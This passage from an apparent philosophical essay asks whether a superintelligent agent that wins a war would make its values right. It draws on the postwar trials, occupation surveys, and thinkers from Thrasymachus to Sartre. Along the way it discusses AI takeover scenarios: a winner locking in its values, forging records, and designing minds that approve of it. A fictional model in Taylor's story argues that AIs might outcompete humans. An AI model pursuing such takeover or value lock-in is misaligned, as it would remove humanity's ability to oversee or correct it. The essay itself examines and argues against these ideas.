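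A winner that put growth first and other goals later, as in the reply to Land, would still be slowed by checking that its successors kept those goals. But growth must end when the colonies run out of room, and speed may then stop being an advantage. The winner could also forbid colonies from skipping the checks to grow faster, and punish any that did. Whether competition would change the winner's values therefore depends partly on whether it could govern its own copies, which distance would make harder.

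### Lasting values without a war

The case for lock-in does not depend on a war. *AGI and Lock-in* considers what would happen if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up a lasting institution and gave it the means to defend itself. Such an agreement could preserve a compromise between their values as firmly as a conqueror could preserve its own. If a paperclip maximiser and a stapler maximiser built a joint successor, it could store its goals, correct errors and guard against rivals in the same way.

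An agent could also prevail by growing first, perhaps without ever fighting a rival. If it settled a galaxy before anyone else arrived, and defence is as easy as Millidge thinks, latecomers would need too many resources to remove it.

Some invented numbers show how much these other routes could matter. Suppose one agent never has a serious rival in 40% of cases, and its values last in half of those. Values would then last by that route in 20% of all cases. In the other 60%, suppose the agents fight 20% of the time, the war has one winner 40% of the time, and the winner's values last half the time. War would then add 2.4%. If the agents settle whenever they don't fight, and a quarter of the settlements produce a lasting joint set of values, settlement would add 12%. Values would last by one of these routes in 34.4% of all cases, and war would account for about 7% of those.

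## How victors change law, records and moral opinion

An agent that won a war decisively could use courts, schools and archives to make its values count as right in law and in people's minds. Human victors have tried this with much weaker tools. The Allied occupation of Germany and Japan after 1945 is a well-documented attempt, and it started a long argument over whether winners can judge losers fairly.

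### Victor's justice at Nuremberg and Tokyo

By the Yalta Conference of February 1945, the Allies had decided to punish war criminals and abolish the Nazi party, its laws and its institutions, according to *Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960*. They then set up what The National WWII Museum's *The Nuremberg Trial and its Legacy* describes as the first international war crimes tribunal. Judges from the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried 22 leading Nazis at Nuremberg, one in his absence, and acquitted three.

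Critics called the Nuremberg trial victor's justice, partly because some of the law was retroactive. The four Allied powers signed the tribunal's charter in August 1945, after Germany had surrendered. It made planning or starting a war of aggression a crime for which individuals could hang. Germany had renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, but the pact set no punishment for leaders who broke it. The judges replied that men who attacked neighbouring countries in breach of treaties must have known they were doing wrong, and that letting them go unpunished would be more unjust than punishing them. Charges such as murdering prisoners raised less difficulty, because such acts had been crimes long before the war.

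Critics also objected that every judge came from the winning side, and that the charter allowed the court to try only people who had acted for the European Axis countries. No Allied commander stood trial for bombing cities, and a Soviet judge helped try Germans for aggression against Poland even though the Soviet Union had invaded eastern Poland in September 1939 under a secret agreement with Germany.

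The winners' own conduct did help one defendant. Prosecutors accused Admiral Karl Dönitz of letting his submarines sink merchant ships without warning. Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, confirmed that American submarines had done the same to Japanese ships from the start of the Pacific war. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare but did not count this towards his sentence.

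The Tokyo trial began in May 1946 with 11 judges, all from countries that had been at war with Japan. The court convicted all 25 defendants who remained at the end and sentenced seven to death. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge, would have acquitted all of them on every charge. He argued that aggressive war had not been a crime in international law at the time, and that winning gave the Allies no power to make it one afterwards. He accepted that victors could try prisoners for breaking the existing laws of war, and that Japanese troops had committed terrible atrocities, but he did not think the evidence showed that these defendants were responsible. He also suggested that the decision to drop the atomic bombs was the closest thing in the Pacific war to the Nazi leaders' orders.

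A man could have helped to start an unjust war without committing any crime the law then recognised, so Japanese nationalists are wrong to treat Pal's dissent as proof of Japan's innocence.

Defenders of the Nuremberg trials point out that the Allies could have shot the Nazi leaders, as the British government had at first preferred. Instead, the defendants got lawyers, a public hearing and some chance of acquittal. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, said the law against aggression would also have to apply to the countries sitting in judgement. That law has been poorly enforced against them since, but unequal enforcement doesn't make the guilty innocent.

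### McNamara's question

Robert McNamara, who later became US defence secretary, analysed bombing operations for the winning side in the Second World War. They included those of General Curtis LeMay, whose aircraft burned 50 square miles of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 civilians in one night. In *The Fog of War*, a documentary by Errol Morris, McNamara recalls LeMay saying that if they had lost, they would all have been prosecuted as war criminals. McNamara agrees, then asks, "what makes it immoral if you lose and not immoral if you win?"

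LeMay's remark is a prediction about courts. McNamara then turns to what people would have thought of the bombing and to what would make it immoral, so he covers all three meanings of "count as right". He seems to think winning made no moral difference, because he says that he and LeMay were behaving as war criminals even though their side had won.

LeMay's and McNamara's arguments would also be just as good or bad if Japan had won the war. In McNamara's account, LeMay thought that burning Tokyo spared tens of thousands of American soldiers who would have died on its beaches. McNamara suggests that destroying much of 67 cities and then dropping two atomic bombs was out of proportion to what the United States was trying to achieve. He also applies the objection about retroactive law to Americans, asking whether any rule at the time forbade killing 100,000 civilians in a night.

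All these complaints depend on a standard that victory did not create. Someone who says the Allies should have tried their own bomber commanders thinks a rule against killing civilians applies to both sides. Pal thought no court should punish people under laws made after the event, and he held the winners to that principle. If winning made the victors' values right, nobody could rightly complain that they had applied justice unequally, unless the victors themselves valued equal treatment.

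The charge of victor's justice doesn't prove that an independent standard exists, because a defendant who thinks all morality is nonsense can still point out that the judges are breaking their own rules. But anyone who calls the trials unjust, and not merely inconsistent, is relying on such a standard.

### What Germans told the occupiers

The Allies could change German law by decree, but changing what Germans believed was much harder. The American military government, known as OMGUS, regularly surveyed people in the areas it controlled. Its interviewers asked whether National Socialism had been a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out. An online archive of historical sources gives the results for a cross-section of adults in the American Zone and in the American and British sectors of Berlin (German History in Documents and Images' *Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism*):

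| | Good idea badly carried out | Bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | 53% | 41% |
| July 1946 | 42% | 48% |
| August 1947 | 55% | 35% |

After two years of occupation, about as many respondents called Nazism a "good idea badly carried out" as at the start. The share was low in 1946 but averaged 52% across all the 1947 surveys, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion*. Severe food shortages in between may have made the past look better. In August 1947, 68% of people under 30 chose this answer, more than in any older group. Many of them had gone to school under the Nazis, who may have shaped moral opinion more successfully than the Allies did.

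The question was vague, however, and people who liked some Nazi promises could choose "good idea" without wanting the regime back. In October 1946, 72% of those surveyed in the American Zone said they would have liked to see Hitler on trial. Interviewers also asked whether people agreed that the extermination of Poles, Jews and other "non-Aryans" had *not* been necessary for German security, and 37% disagreed. This result is often quoted too confidently. Do Rzeczy's *The support of Germans for extermination of Poles and Jews*, for example, says that 37% thought the extermination had been necessary, but some of them may have been confused by the double negative.

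#### Opinions of the trials

Most Germans in the American Zone thought the main Nuremberg trial was fair. In seven surveys between October 1945 and August 1946, an average of 79% said so and 4% called it unfair. In a survey of 2,983 people after the verdicts, described in German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey on the Public Response to the Nuremberg Trials*, 78% called the trial fair and 6% unfair. More respondents thought the sentences were too mild (21%) than too harsh (9%).

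The respondents knew the occupiers were asking the questions, so some may have said what they thought the Americans wanted to hear. That could have inflated the figures for fairness. It also makes the answers about National Socialism more striking, because people trying to please the Americans would presumably have called it a bad idea.

Germans complained of victor's justice more often during the trials that followed the first one, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey on German Attitudes toward the Nuremberg Trials*. Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Reception history* adds that parts of German society repeatedly questioned the courts' authority. By 1950, after several years of Allied control, Germans still did not agree on whether the Allies had judged fairly.

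Denazification, the programme for removing Nazis from important jobs, also lost support. The share of those surveyed who were satisfied with it fell from about half in its first winter to a sixth by January 1949. Two-thirds still thought it important to hold people responsible for furthering National Socialism. Their most common complaint was that the programme treated minor party members too harshly compared with major ones. Like many critics of Nuremberg, they accepted the standard but objected to how the authorities applied it.

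*OMGUS Survey on the Choice between National Socialism and Communism*, published by German History in Documents and Images, reports that when people were asked to choose between the two, the share choosing National Socialism rose from about 15% in 1946 to 40% in February 1949. The archive takes this as an implicit rejection of political developments in the western zones. But the rise may not indicate a revival of Nazism, because democracy was not one of the choices and the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin at the time. In July 1948, 95% of people in the American Zone preferred a democratic government for western Germany alone to a communist one for the whole country.

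Over a longer period, admiration for Hitler faded. The Insider, an online news outlet, reports that 10% of Germans named him as their greatest statesman in 1950, compared with 35% for Bismarck. By 1967, only 2% named Hitler, and 60% named Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor. The Insider sees the 1950 result as a sign that Germans were still loyal to Hitler, but 10% is weak evidence for that. The change by 1967 came after years of elected government and growing prosperity, so the Allied victory made it possible but was not the only cause.

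### Regimes that spread after a victory

Victories can also change institutions in countries that neither won nor lost. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that sudden rises and falls of great powers set off waves of regime change. He examines four such shifts in the twentieth century. Democracy spread after the First World War, fascism during the Great Depression, both democracy and communism after the Second World War, and democracy again after the Soviet Union collapsed.

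Gunitsky thinks a rising power can spread its system in three ways. It can impose the system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. It can change other countries' incentives through trade and aid, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan. Other countries may also imitate it because its success suggests that its system works. He argues that regimes can become morally appealing simply because they have triumphed.

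He tests the idea statistically in an earlier article, *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), which covers 1900 to 2000. He measures power mainly with an index that includes military spending and energy use, and checks whether changes in a leading state's share of power precede changes in how democratic other countries are. The models for the United States use roughly 7,000 observations, each covering one country in one year, and account for influences such as a country's wealth and whether its neighbours are democracies.

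Other countries tended to become more democratic when the American share of power rose and less democratic when the Soviet share rose. In the article's *Robustness Checks*, the American result was still statistically significant in five of six versions that measured power by GDP. The evidence on Nazi Germany is weaker, with only about 500 observations. The effect could easily have been chance in one version, but it was significant when Gunitsky averaged changes in power over five years.

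Reviewers liked Gunitsky's book but questioned the order of events in the Soviet case. Kyle Lascurettes points out in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019) that, by Gunitsky's own index, the Soviet Union was stronger than the United States in the mid-1980s and declined most steeply between 1990 and 1992. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had already begun to fall by then, so their collapse may have helped cause the loss of Soviet power that was supposed to explain it. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms may have started the decline, but says it affected other countries in similar ways to earlier shocks.

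Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014), in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, argue that economic shocks bring down dictatorships and that democracy elsewhere then affects what replaces them. If they are right, some democratic waves depended less on victory than they seem to.

Even if Gunitsky is right about what caused the waves, they are weak evidence that people came to share the winner's values. A country can adopt a constitution because foreign troops are present or because it needs a loan. Imitation is the best evidence of changed beliefs, and Gunitsky considers it the main cause of the wave after the First World War, but that wave collapsed completely. In an article for The Page 99 Test (2017), a blog about books, he calls the Versailles settlement "an ill-fated victory" because Germany and the Soviet Union, which had no part in negotiating it, later offered their own models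 of the modern state.

Force has a mixed record too. More than 40% of states where foreigners impose a new regime have a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Many were probably unstable already, so foreign intervention may not have caused all these wars. During the Cold War, democracy declined about as much after American interventions as after Soviet ones, which suggests that a powerful state doesn't always spread the system it has at home.

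### When the losers' values survive

The Union defeated the Confederacy in the American Civil War in 1865 and abolished slavery, but its victory did not settle whether white Americans thought Black people were their equals. After federal troops stopped protecting the new order in 1877, white Southern politicians took the vote away from most Black citizens and imposed segregation, which lasted into the 1960s. Defenders of the Confederacy also spread a history of the war that played down slavery.

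Conquerors sometimes adopt the values of the people they defeat. Mongol armies sacked Baghdad in 1258 and killed the caliph, but in 1295 Ghazan, the Mongol ruler of Persia, converted to Islam. The Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century and forced Chinese men to wear the Manchu hairstyle, but they kept the Confucian examinations for choosing officials and studied the classics themselves.

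In these cases, the winners depended on the people they had defeated. The Mongols needed Persian officials to collect taxes, and the Manchus were too few to govern China alone. A superintelligent winner might not need the losers for anything.

### Records that winners control

Victors can also falsify the record of what happened, at least for a while. In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them in the forest at Katyn. At Nuremberg, Soviet prosecutors blamed the Germans. The judges left Katyn out of their verdict, but the Soviet government kept blaming the Germans until 1990. In 1992 the Russian government released the order to kill the prisoners, which the Soviet leadership had signed and kept in its archives.

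The lie failed partly because the people who told it had kept the proof, and partly because Poles abroad kept telling the true story. A superintelligent winner could silence every witness and destroy every document or replace it with a convincing forgery. Later generations might then have no way to discover who had committed a massacre. Their mistaken beliefs might lead them to judge the winner far too kindly, but would not change what had happened.

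### Designing the people who will judge

After the Second World War, the Allies had to work with people who already had consciences and memories. When they banned a textbook, parents could still contradict its replacement at home. A superintelligent winner might design later minds to approve of its values from the start. If those values were also locked in, meaning they could no longer change, there could be nobody left who was able to object.

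The "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* have this kind of power over human beings. Lewis answers the objection that every generation shapes the consciences of the next. He says earlier teachers passed on a morality they thought also applied to themselves, like grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The Conditioners are more like poultry farmers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

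Lewis thinks the Conditioners would also have trouble deciding which conscience to produce. They regard every moral standard as something they can manufacture, so they can't appeal to any standard for guidance. He argues that this leaves them only their own impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and chance. This may not follow, since someone could study how consciences form and still care sincerely about other people's suffering. But if the Conditioners do have a good reason for their choice, they must have had it before they made everyone agree with them.

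The agreement itself would be no evidence that they had chosen well. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a winner's values are right, then learns that a billion minds approve of them. If the winner built those minds to approve of whatever it valued, they would have approved whether it was right or wrong, so the outsider should still say 30%. An independent critic's approval would be more informative. If the critic approves of 80% of correct values and 40% of mistaken ones, a favourable verdict should raise the outsider's estimate to about 46%, because

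(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

A winner that wanted to know whether it was right would therefore have a reason to build minds that could disagree with it.

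## Doctrines on which victory makes right

A victor can control what later generations believe about right and wrong. The last step of the claim is that winning also makes the victor's values right. Of the several famous passages in philosophy and history that seem to support this step, most mean something else.

The claim that a war's winners decide which values count as right requires victory as ground, the view that winning makes the winner right. On this view, neither side was right before the war ended. It is easy to confuse with victory as evidence, the view that winning is only a sign that the winner was right all along, as a high exam mark is a sign that a student already understood the subject.

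### Thrasymachus and the advantage of the stronger

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, tells Socrates that justice is nothing but the advantage of the stronger, by which he means whoever rules. He argues that every government, whether a democracy or a tyranny, makes laws that serve itself and punishes people who break them.

Thrasymachus admits to Socrates that rulers sometimes make mistakes, and he also thinks that subjects act justly when they obey. But a ruler may mistakenly order something that harms the ruler. Suppose a victorious paperclip maximiser orders its defeated rivals to melt down a machine, not realising that it needs the machine to make paperclips. The rivals can't both obey the winner and serve its advantage, so justice can't consist of both.

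Another listener, Cleitophon, suggests that Thrasymachus meant whatever the stronger *believes* to be its advantage. Thrasymachus rejects this, replying that a ruler who makes a mistake is not, strictly speaking, a ruler at that moment, just as a doctor who misjudges an illness is not acting as a doctor. A superintelligence would come closer to this infallible ruler than any human has. Cleitophon's version would have been easier to defend, because it avoids the contradiction by making justice the same as obedience. The winner's values would then count as right only in the sense that the winner enforces them.

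Socrates also argues that a true ruler must work for the subjects' benefit, just as a true doctor works for the patient's. This argument is less convincing because, as Thrasymachus points out, shepherds fatten sheep for the owner's sake. A superintelligent winner could be very skilled at ruling and treat its subjects the same way.

Thrasymachus undermines his own definition further when he praises tyrants. He describes a man who seizes the citizens' property and then enslaves them, and calls this the most complete form of injustice. If justice were the advantage of the stronger, a successful tyrant would be perfectly just. Thrasymachus can call him unjust only by relying on a standard that the tyrant didn't create. He may think that justice is a trap for naive people, which would be a reason to ignore justice. The True Knowledge in MacLeod's novel involves a similar refusal to care about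 morality.

### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC, during a long war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral. The historian Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue, much of which he probably composed himself. In it, the Athenians say that "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power". They don't argue that they deserve their empire or that the Melians have wronged them.

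The Athenians claim that justice applies only between parties of equal strength. They never say that winning would make their cause just. On their view, two equally strong superintelligent agents could make claims of justice against each other. Once one of them had won decisively, the question of right would no longer arise between them, so victory would not make the winner right.

The philosopher David Hume later defended a milder version of this idea. He imagined rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, and thought we would owe them kindness but not, strictly speaking, justice. If he was right, a winner that tortured the losers would still be acting badly, though they would have no claim of justice against it.

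The Melians reply that appeals to fairness protect everyone, including the Athenians, who may one day need mercy themselves. The Athenians are willing to take that risk. After a siege, they killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 settlers to occupy the island. Sparta defeated Athens about 11 years later. The Melians' argument for restraint applies only to a ruler who could fall, so a superintelligent winner that had made its position permanent could ignore it.

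### Spinoza on right and power

The Dutch philosopher Spinoza, in *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), comes closer to identifying right with power. He argues that big fish eat small ones "by sovereign natural right", because nature has a right to do whatever it can and every individual thing is part of nature. People living without a government likewise have a right to do anything they can, whether they follow reason or desire. In his view, nature forbids only what nobody wants to do and nobody can do.

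Spinoza thinks promises don't limit this right. If a robber forces you to promise him your goods, you may pretend to agree and then escape. If you sincerely promise to eat nothing for 20 days and then realise how much this would harm you, you may break that promise too. In his view, an agreement binds people only while keeping it is useful to them, and a ruler keeps the right to command only while he has the power to enforce his commands.

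A superintelligent agent that won a war would therefore have a right to rule, in Spinoza's sense. But the loser would also have had a right to resist as hard as it could, and would have a right to rebel if it ever grew strong enough. Because both sides have such rights, the winner's right to rule cannot show that its values are better than the loser's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Political Philosophy* explains why "might makes right" is a misleading summary of Spinoza's view. When Spinoza says that someone acts by right, he means only that no standard outside nature forbids the action. Cortés may have conquered the Aztecs by right in this sense, but that doesn't make the conquest the right thing to do. Spinoza still judges individuals by whether they preserve and increase their own power to live and act, and states by whether they increase the power of the people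 as a whole.

By that second standard, a state could win a war and still be a bad state. Spinoza expected rulers to avoid the worst abuses because they depend on their subjects' obedience, and quoted Seneca's remark that no one keeps a violent rule for long. A superintelligence that ran its own factories and police might not need anyone to obey it. It could then keep its right in Spinoza's sense while doing nothing for its subjects' welfare.

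### Rousseau's objection

Rousseau attacks the supposed right of the strongest in *The Social Contract* (1762), book I, chapter 3. He argues that if strength creates right, anyone who becomes stronger than the ruler takes over the ruler's right, and disobedience becomes legitimate as soon as people can get away with it. Such a right disappears whenever the force behind it does, so calling it a right adds nothing to calling it force.

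Rousseau gives the example of a robber who stops him at the edge of a wood. The robber's pistol can force Rousseau to give up his purse. But if he could safely keep it, he would have no duty to hand it over, even though the pistol is also a kind of power. Spinoza would agree about the purse, since he thinks the victim may trick the robber. He simply doesn't think a right to rule gives anyone else a duty that outlasts the ruler's power.

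Value lock-in does not answer Rousseau, even though a winner that no one could ever overthrow would never lose its right. Suppose two agents each conquer a galaxy by the same methods, and a natural disaster destroys one of them after a thousand years while the other rules forever. If permanence made values right, the two winners would differ in rightness because of an accident that had nothing to do with their values. The surviving winner can also force everyone to obey, so saying that they ought to obey would not change what they do.

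A defender could reply that moral claims don't need to change what people do. Torture is wrong even when nobody can stop the torturer. This is a fair point, but it separates what is right from what anyone can enforce, which makes victory as ground harder to believe. The defender now has to explain why winning creates a duty to accept the winner's values when robbing someone at gunpoint doesn't create a duty to hand over the money. That explanation would have to come from a theory of what makes moral claims true, not from the winner's military strength.

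### Battle as a legal procedure

In *The Verdict of Battle* (2012), the Yale law professor James Whitman argues that Europeans once treated the result of a battle as a binding verdict. In The New Republic's account of the book, the practice lasted roughly from the early eighteenth century to the mid-nineteenth. An army only had to force its enemy to retreat from the field, not destroy it or ravage the countryside, and diplomats would take this victory into account when they negotiated peace. The publisher's description, which Legal History Blog (2012) reprinted, compares a pitched battle to a trial whose result both sides had agreed to accept, even when it decided the fate of a kingdom.

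Whitman's main example is Silesia, a rich province that Prussia took from Austria in the 1740s. The example also shows the limits of the practice, because Austria gave up most of the province by treaty in 1742 but later fought the Seven Years' War partly to get it back. In *Trial by Sword*, a review of the book, Sumption admires Whitman's learning but thinks a taste for paradox gets in the way of his judgement.

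Even if Whitman is right about eighteenth-century battles, they don't show that victory itself makes the winner right. A penalty shoot-out decides which football team advances because both teams accepted the rules before the match. If a stranger ran onto the pitch and scored, the goal wouldn't count. Likewise, a battle could settle who owned Silesia only because rulers already accepted a rule that battles settle such disputes. The winner's claim depends on that rule and on a duty to keep agreements, and the battle creates neither. The defendants at the war crimes trials after 1945 had made no such agreement with the Allies.

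An agreement of this kind also covers only what the parties can give away. Two kings can agree that the winner will get a province, and two superintelligent agents could agree that the loser will rewrite itself to pursue the winner's goal. The loser might then have a duty to do it. But their agreement could not make cruelty right, just as a bet between two mathematicians could not make a theorem true.

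#### Could superintelligent agents agree to such a battle?

A limited battle could help agents that disagree about their chances in a full war. In the metal example, no division satisfies both agents if A puts its own chance of winning at 60% and B puts its own at 70%. If they could fight a small battle for all the metal, with the same odds as the full war but a loss of only 0.01 each, both would prefer it to the full war. A would expect 0.59 instead of 0.50, and B would expect 0.69 instead of 0.55. Unlike a lottery, the battle doesn't require them to agree on the odds in advance.

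But if B lost the small battle, it would still have most of its army, and it might decide that it had been unlucky and start the full war instead of giving up all the metal. European kings had some reason to accept defeat because they would have to deal with other rulers again. Two superintelligent agents fighting for permanent control would have no later dealings to protect, so they would need to bind themselves to the result in a way that neither could undo.

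Agents that could bind themselves so firmly would often have better options than fighting. If they agreed on the odds, they could divide the metal or hold a lottery. War between such agents seems most likely when trust has failed, and then the loser has not agreed to treat the result as a verdict.

Kant makes a similar point in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He writes that where no court can judge between states, neither side can be called an unjust enemy, and the outcome of the war decides which side is in the right, as if it were a judgement of God. He is describing what happens when there is no proper judge, though out of context the passage seems to treat victory as the ground of right. Later in the essay he says that victory does not decide what is right. In his view, reason condemns war as a way of settling such questions and requires states to form a peaceful federation.

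Kant would also forbid methods of war that destroy the trust needed to make peace, such as assassination and poisoning. He warns that a war of extermination could bring perpetual peace only in a vast graveyard. An agent that aimed to delete every copy of its rival would be fighting such a war, and if it succeeded, no loser would remain to accept the outcome as a verdict.

### Hegel and Sartre on the judgement of history

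In his *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel describes world history as the world's court of judgement, borrowing a line from a poem by Schiller. He says that in each age one people advances the development of freedom, and that other peoples have no rights against it during that age. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper takes Hegel to mean that might is right and that success is the only test of a state.

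Other readers think this reverses Hegel's view. He says in the same part of the book that history's judgement is not the verdict of mere might. Elsewhere he ridicules Karl Ludwig von Haller, a Swiss writer who thought God had ordained the rule of the mighty. Walter Kaufmann, who defended Hegel against Popper, pointed out that Hegel calls some states bad by a standard other than success. On this reading, a victory matters to history only if it advances freedom, a standard that victory doesn't create.

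The second reading fits Hegel's text better, although what he says about peoples without rights remains troubling. It also does little to justify a superintelligent winner's values. If a paperclip maximiser conquered everyone and abolished freedom, the result would be wrong by Hegel's standard. If it could also keep things that way forever, Hegel would have been wrong to be confident that history develops towards freedom.

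In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre imagines that after his death some people decide to establish fascism and others are too cowardly to stop them. Fascism will then be "the truth of man", he says, "and so much the worse for us." On one reading, a fascist victory would make fascist values true, since Sartre thinks no God or fixed human nature makes other values true. His view would then resemble the young Holmes's remark about truth and the strongest nation.

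The rest of the sentence makes that reading doubtful. If victory made fascism right, there would be nothing "worse" about it. Sartre is discussing what human beings are, and he thinks they have no nature apart from what they do. If everyone chose or accepted fascism, it would be true that humans were fascists. He doesn't say they would have chosen well, and in the same lecture he says that people who hide from their freedom deserve criticism. He wanted his audience to see that nothing would guarantee a better outcome unless they acted.

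### Victory as evidence

Medieval courts sometimes settled disputes by duel, in the belief that God would not let the honest party lose. They treated victory as evidence that the winner's cause had been just before the fight began. This doctrine doesn't lead to step 5, since it assumes a standard of right independent of the war. But if being right makes a side more likely to win, someone who is unsure which side is right could still learn something from the result.

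How much they could learn depends on how often the right side wins. Suppose exactly one side is right, and the right side wins 60% of such wars. For someone who begins by giving each side a 50% chance of being right, the winner's chance rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

So an observer who had given the eventual winner a 50% chance of being right should raise it only to 60% after the victory. A 10% chance would rise to about 14%, and a 1% chance to about 1.5%. Someone who had good reasons to think a side's values were terrible should still think so after it won.

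The effect is smaller still if both sides may be wrong. Suppose the observer gives each side a 20% chance of being right, which leaves a 60% chance that neither is. If neither is right, each side is equally likely to win. Victory then raises the winner's chance of being right only from 20% to 24%. Both sides would probably be wrong in a war between an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with staplers.

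Several victories would be stronger evidence. Suppose the same values won five wars, and had a 60% chance of winning each war if right and a 40% chance if wrong. The probability that they are right would then rise from 50% to about 88%. But this calculation assumes that the wars are independent tests, and the winner of one war usually enters the next with more territory and weapons. A decisive war would also be the last, so it would provide only one result.

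#### Why moral agents might win

In *Moral Reality Check (a short story)* (2023), Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, explores a reason to expect the right side to win. Derek, a researcher at a fictional AI company, suspects that the company's language model predicts human writing by treating human ethics as a distorted version of some purer morality. He strengthens the concepts in the model that seem to represent reason and morality, then questions the model with a colleague, Janet.

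The altered model tells them that moral agents can coordinate well and find the truth together, and therefore gain more influence over the future than other agents. Derek sums this up as "Right makes might." The model follows a principle like Kant's, that you should act only on rules you could want everyone to follow. Under this principle, Alice can't justify stealing from Bob by saying she prefers to have the money, because Bob could say the same. The model predicts that agents that accept such rules will cooperate even if they want different things, and will restrict the power of those who break them.

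Socrates argues similarly against Thrasymachus that thieves who constantly cheated one another could never carry out a robbery, so even they need some justice among themselves. Justice is plausibly one source of strength. An army whose officers steal its soldiers' pay will probably fight badly, and a country whose allies trust it has an advantage over one that betrays its allies.

But the example of the thieves also shows the flaw in the inference. The fair gang is more successful at robbing its victims. Its success is evidence that its members treat one another well, but little evidence of how they treat outsiders. In Taylor's story, the model admits that humans would often break its rules and might die out after AIs had fairly outcompeted them for jobs and land. Janet is alarmed partly because its arguments seem good to her.

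She and Derek then train a second version of the model to criticise the first. One objection is that the principle about universal rules does not settle what an agent should want, so an agent could follow consistent rules while pursuing something horrible. A paperclip maximiser might keep every contract it signed, win its allies' trust and still aim to cover the Earth with paperclips. Another objection is that AIs with different systems of rules may see one another as rule-breakers and fight. Both sides could be conscientious, and the winner might win only because it had more computers.

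Superintelligent agents could also coordinate without being moral, for example because they were copies with a single goal or could read each other's code. One reader of the story adds that a sufficiently powerful paperclip maximiser would not need human cooperation, so it would have no reason to make a deal with us. A reputation for decency helps humans find allies, but such an agent would gain nothing from it.

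Wickedness can also be an advantage, because an agent willing to poison its enemy's water or hold the enemy's people hostage has options that a more scrupulous agent rejects. If the right side won only 40% of such wars, victory would be evidence against the winner, and an observer who had given each side a 50% chance of being right would lower the winner's chance to 40%. The right side's actual win rate might be above or below 50%.

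Derek cites the Allied victory in the Second World War as support for his view. But Stalin's Soviet Union was one of the Allies and did much of the fighting, so the war was a poor test of whether moral societies win. A better estimate would need a long list of wars, with the right side marked in each. Whoever made the list could not use victory to decide which side was right, or the right side would win every time by definition. They would have to judge values some other way, such as by how each side treated its prisoners. They could apply the same test to a superintelligent winner, whose plans for the losers would be far better evidence of its values than its victory.

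## What each account of moral truth says about the winner's values

Agents A and B go to war over whether factories may use workers that suffer. A thinks this is fine if it makes the workers produce more, and B thinks it is wrong. Two possible histories of the war are identical until the deciding battle, which A wins in one and B wins in the other. If victory makes values right, the sentence "A's values are right" must be true in the first history, because A won, and false in the second.

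Philosophers with different theories of moral truth can all apply this two-histories test, but it has to concern basic values, because wars change particular duties. If A wins and makes everyone drive on the left, driving on the right becomes dangerous and therefore wrong. The principle that people shouldn't endanger others for no reason is the same in both histories.

The sentence also has to keep its meaning. If a conqueror made the metre 10% longer, someone who had been 1.76 metres tall would measure 1.60 but wouldn't have shrunk.

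| Theory | Does the truth of "A's values are right" depend on who wins? |
|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | No |
| Naturalist realism | No, but the winner may change what the word "right" refers to |
| Relativism | No, once the speaker names a standard |
| Constructivism and ideal-observer theories | It depends on whose attitudes count |
| Expressivism | This is a moral question, and anyone can answer no |
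| Error theory | No, because the sentence is false either way |

### Moral facts that outlast the war

Non-naturalist realists think moral facts are real but are not among the facts natural science studies. A scientist could discover that the workers are in pain, but it would be a further fact that their pain is bad. If it is wrong to make them suffer for higher output, it is wrong in both histories.

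A realist could still side with the winner by proposing a basic moral principle that everyone ought to do whatever the winner wants, much as some believers think people ought to do whatever God commands. The definition of realism doesn't exclude this principle, but it would need a separate argument. Even if the principle were true and A won, A would still be mistaken about why the factories were acceptable. A thinks they are acceptable whoever wins, but under this principle they would be acceptable only because A had won.

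Naturalist realists think moral facts are natural facts. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defines their view as the claim that objective natural facts make some moral statements true. For example, wrongness might consist in causing needless suffering. A's factories would then be wrong in both histories if the suffering in them was needless.

Naturalists also have to explain how the word "right" came to refer to one natural property and not another. Many say it works in a similar way to "water", which refers to H₂O because people were responding to H₂O when they used the word. Jackson and Pettit's *Moral Functionalism* argues that "right" refers to whatever property plays the role that ordinary moral thinking gives to rightness. On both accounts, what the word refers to depends on how a community thinks and speaks, which a victor can change.

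### Moral Twin Earth

Since 1991, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have argued against naturalists with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They imagine a planet much like ours whose people use "right" and "good" much as we do. These people think about well-being when they apply the words, usually act on their conclusions and treat those conclusions as very important. But a different natural property guides their use of the words. For example, our morality might be mainly about good results, and theirs mainly about duties that hold even when breaking them would have better results.

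*Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow 2024) retells the story with Sonya, from Earth, and Kano, from the other world. Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says it isn't. If "obligatory" picks out a different property in each community, both claims could be true, yet Sonya and Kano seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that naturalists who accept such a theory of meaning are really relativists.

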